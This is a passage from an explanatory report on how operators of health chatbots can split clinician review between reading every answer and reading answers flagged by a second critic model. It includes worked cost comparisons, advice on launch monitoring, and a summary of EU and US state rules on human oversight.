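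Reviewing a draft differs from triage because a fluent draft encourages approval, while a flag signals that something may be wrong. Flags could therefore make reviewers more alert, but they could also make them less careful with unflagged answers. A clinician who knows that the second model has passed an answer may skim it and miss the faults that the random sample is meant to reveal. The obvious precaution is to mix flagged and unflagged answers in one queue and hide which is which.

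False flags are another risk. When faults are rare, even a good critic's flags are mostly false, and after a few weeks reviewers may start to dismiss flags quickly. Reading everything is probably worse for attention, though, because faults make up an even smaller share of what the reviewer sees. The clinicians who audited Ash had more flags than they could handle, which suggests that the number of flags matters, as well as the share that are correct.

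Showing the critic's reason with each flag saves time if the reason is correct. But the judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested often gave reasons that differed from the clinicians' concerns, and a wrong reason could lead a hurried reviewer to clear a faulty answer. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the reason only after the clinician has recorded a verdict, though the clinician would then get no help finding the passage that prompted the flag.

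These conclusions are inferred from similar tasks. None of the four deployments tested its reviewers with planted faults, and neither Flo Health nor the Mayo team compared clinicians who saw the critic's verdict with clinicians who didn't. An operator can test its own clinicians by slipping some answers with known faults into the queue each week and counting how many they catch. The planted faults need to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overestimate how many real faults the clinicians catch.

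### Comparing the policies at 10,000 answers a week

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week and 1% of them, or 100, are faulty. A clinician takes three minutes to read an answer and notices 85% of the faults. The second model wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers. All these numbers are assumptions, but they fall within the range of the evidence so far.

Under full review, clinicians read 10,000 answers at 3 minutes each, which takes 500 hours, and find 85 faulty answers. A critic with 90% recall flags 90 faulty answers and 495 acceptable ones. Reading those 585 takes about 29 hours, and clinicians find 85% of the 90 faulty answers, or about 77. The table also includes a critic with 60% recall, a 5% random sample on its own, and each critic combined with a random sample of 500 answers it did not flag.

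| Policy | Answers read | Clinician hours | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 500 | 85 |
| Critic with 90% recall | 585 | 29 | 77 |
| Critic with 60% recall | 555 | 28 | 51 |
| 5% random sample | 500 | 25 | 4 |
| Critic with 90% recall, plus 500 unflagged answers | 1,085 | 54 | 77 |
| Critic with 60% recall, plus 500 unflagged answers | 1,055 | 53 | 53 |

With the better critic, clinicians find nine-tenths of the faults that full review would find, in about 6% of the time. Full review catches 8 or 9 more faults but takes 471 more hours, or about 55 hours for each extra fault. At the invented price of $10 per review from the discussion of thresholds, each extra fault costs about $11,000 to find. That would be far too much to spend on finding a vague sentence, but it might be reasonable for finding advice that could put somebody in hospital.

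With the weaker critic, clinicians miss 34 faults that full review would have found. The workload is barely different from that with the stronger critic, since almost all the flags are false in either case. An operator who looks only at the hours and the number of flags therefore can't tell which critic it has.

Clinicians spend 25 hours a week reviewing a random sample of 500 unflagged answers. Over four weeks, they would find about 2 faults in the sample with the better critic and about 7 with the weaker one. This difference helps the operator learn whether the critic is missing a tenth of the faults or nearly half. An operator under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut this review first because it finds so few faults.

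The result depends most on how well clinicians read. The table assumes that they notice 85% of faults under every policy, but their attention may slip when only one answer in a hundred is faulty. If clinicians reading every answer noticed fewer than 76.5% of the faults, they would find fewer faults than clinicians who read only the answers flagged by the better critic and noticed 85% of the faults in those. However, if false flags tire reviewers, the figures for critic-led review are too high.

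The comparison also depends on whether clinicians and the critic miss the same faults. In the table, their misses are unrelated. If every fault that the better critic misses is also too subtle for clinicians to notice, both policies find 85 faults. If clinicians would notice every fault that the critic misses, critic-led review finds only 75. In California, the chatbot and the human reviewers each caught errors that the other missed, which suggests that their misses only partly overlap.

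Flagged answers may take longer to read because the clinician has to work out whether the critic is right. Even at ten minutes each, the better critic's 585 flags would take about 98 hours, a fifth of the time for full review. The saving shrinks faster if more of the chatbot's answers are faulty. At the 28% fault rate that physicians found at the Mayo Clinic, the same critic would flag 2,880 of the 10,000 answers, which would take 144 hours to read at three minutes each. At that fault rate, the clinicians' time would be better spent on improving the chatbot.

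### When to read everything, and when to stop

At launch, nobody knows the chatbot's fault rate or the critic's recall on real conversations, and reading everything reveals both. Flo Health learned that its Critic wasn't good enough by having clinicians read the first 5,000 responses. If 1% of 5,000 answers are faulty, clinicians who notice 85% of the faulty ones will find about 42. The operator can run the critic over the same answers without showing anyone its verdicts. A critic with 90% recall would flag about 38 of the 42, and one with 60% recall would flag about 25, so 42 faulty answers are enough to tell a good critic from a poor one.

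An operator can keep the launch small so that clinicians can keep up. Alan first offered Mo only to its own employees, then to a small share of its members under specially selected GPs, and then to half of its members with all the trained GPs taking part. Each stage lasted until the service met set targets for safety and stability. The AMIE team treated 10 patients, then stopped recruiting until staff had read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked.

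If the critic does well, the operator can switch to reading only the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The operator should decide beforehand which findings would make it return to reading everything. In the example above, these could be seven faults in a month's sample when two were expected, or a single fault that could have caused serious harm.

A substantial change to the chatbot is another reason to return temporarily to full review. Halfway through the AMIE study, slow responses forced the team to switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team expected little loss of quality, and physicians were watching every chat in case quality did drop. An operator relying on a critic would have known the critic's recall only on the old model's answers. At 10,000 answers a week, reading one day's answers would take about 71 hours. That wouldn't be enough to measure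 recall, but it should expose a widespread new fault.

Some subjects may justify full review permanently. If 3% of the answers concern medicines in pregnancy, clinicians can read all 300 of them in 15 hours a week and use the critic to screen the rest. The operator would then depend on a model to recognise the subject, which is easier than recognising a subtle mistake. McGee and colleagues similarly suggest sorting questions by risk. For the most dangerous subjects, even full review comes too late if the user has already acted on the answer, so the operator should hold the reply until a clinician approves it or have the chatbot decline the question.

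Small services may not need a critic. CataractBot's reviewers improved the chatbot because a senior surgeon added many of their corrections to the approved documents. The share of answers that reviewers accepted as accurate and complete rose from about 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. Clinicians who see only flagged answers would have fewer chances to notice what is missing from the documents.

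A policy of reading everything can easily leave some answers unread without anyone having chosen which. Sachdeva and colleagues think that reviewers ignored questions about individual patients partly because corrections to those answers couldn't go into the shared documents and so wouldn't reduce future work. In the AMIE study, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read the chat before seeing the patient. Before claiming full review, an operator should measure how many answers clinicians open and how long each stays open.

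### What the law requires

The law seldom requires a clinician to read every answer, but in some places it restricts what a chatbot may do without one.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. A health chatbot is usually high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. One that only explains a wellness programme may not be. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them. It also specifically requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under other articles, the company must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

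Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, so reviewing flagged answers could satisfy it. An operator would have a much stronger case if it could show the flagging model's recall on real conversations, and reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers is the natural way to meet the monitoring duty. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

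Much of the specific regulation in the United States comes from the states. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message needs a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice isn't necessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Reviewing a flagged answer an hour after the patient received it would probably not meet that condition, so a service that relies on a second model to flag answers should include the notice.

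Illinois goes further for therapy and, since August 2025, has prohibited companies from offering it through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals can use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but they may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment recommendations that they haven't reviewed and approved. In Nevada, a 2025 law bars companies from offering AI systems that provide what would count as professional mental health care. A critic that sorts replies after clients have received them, however high its recall, would not make such a service legal in either state.
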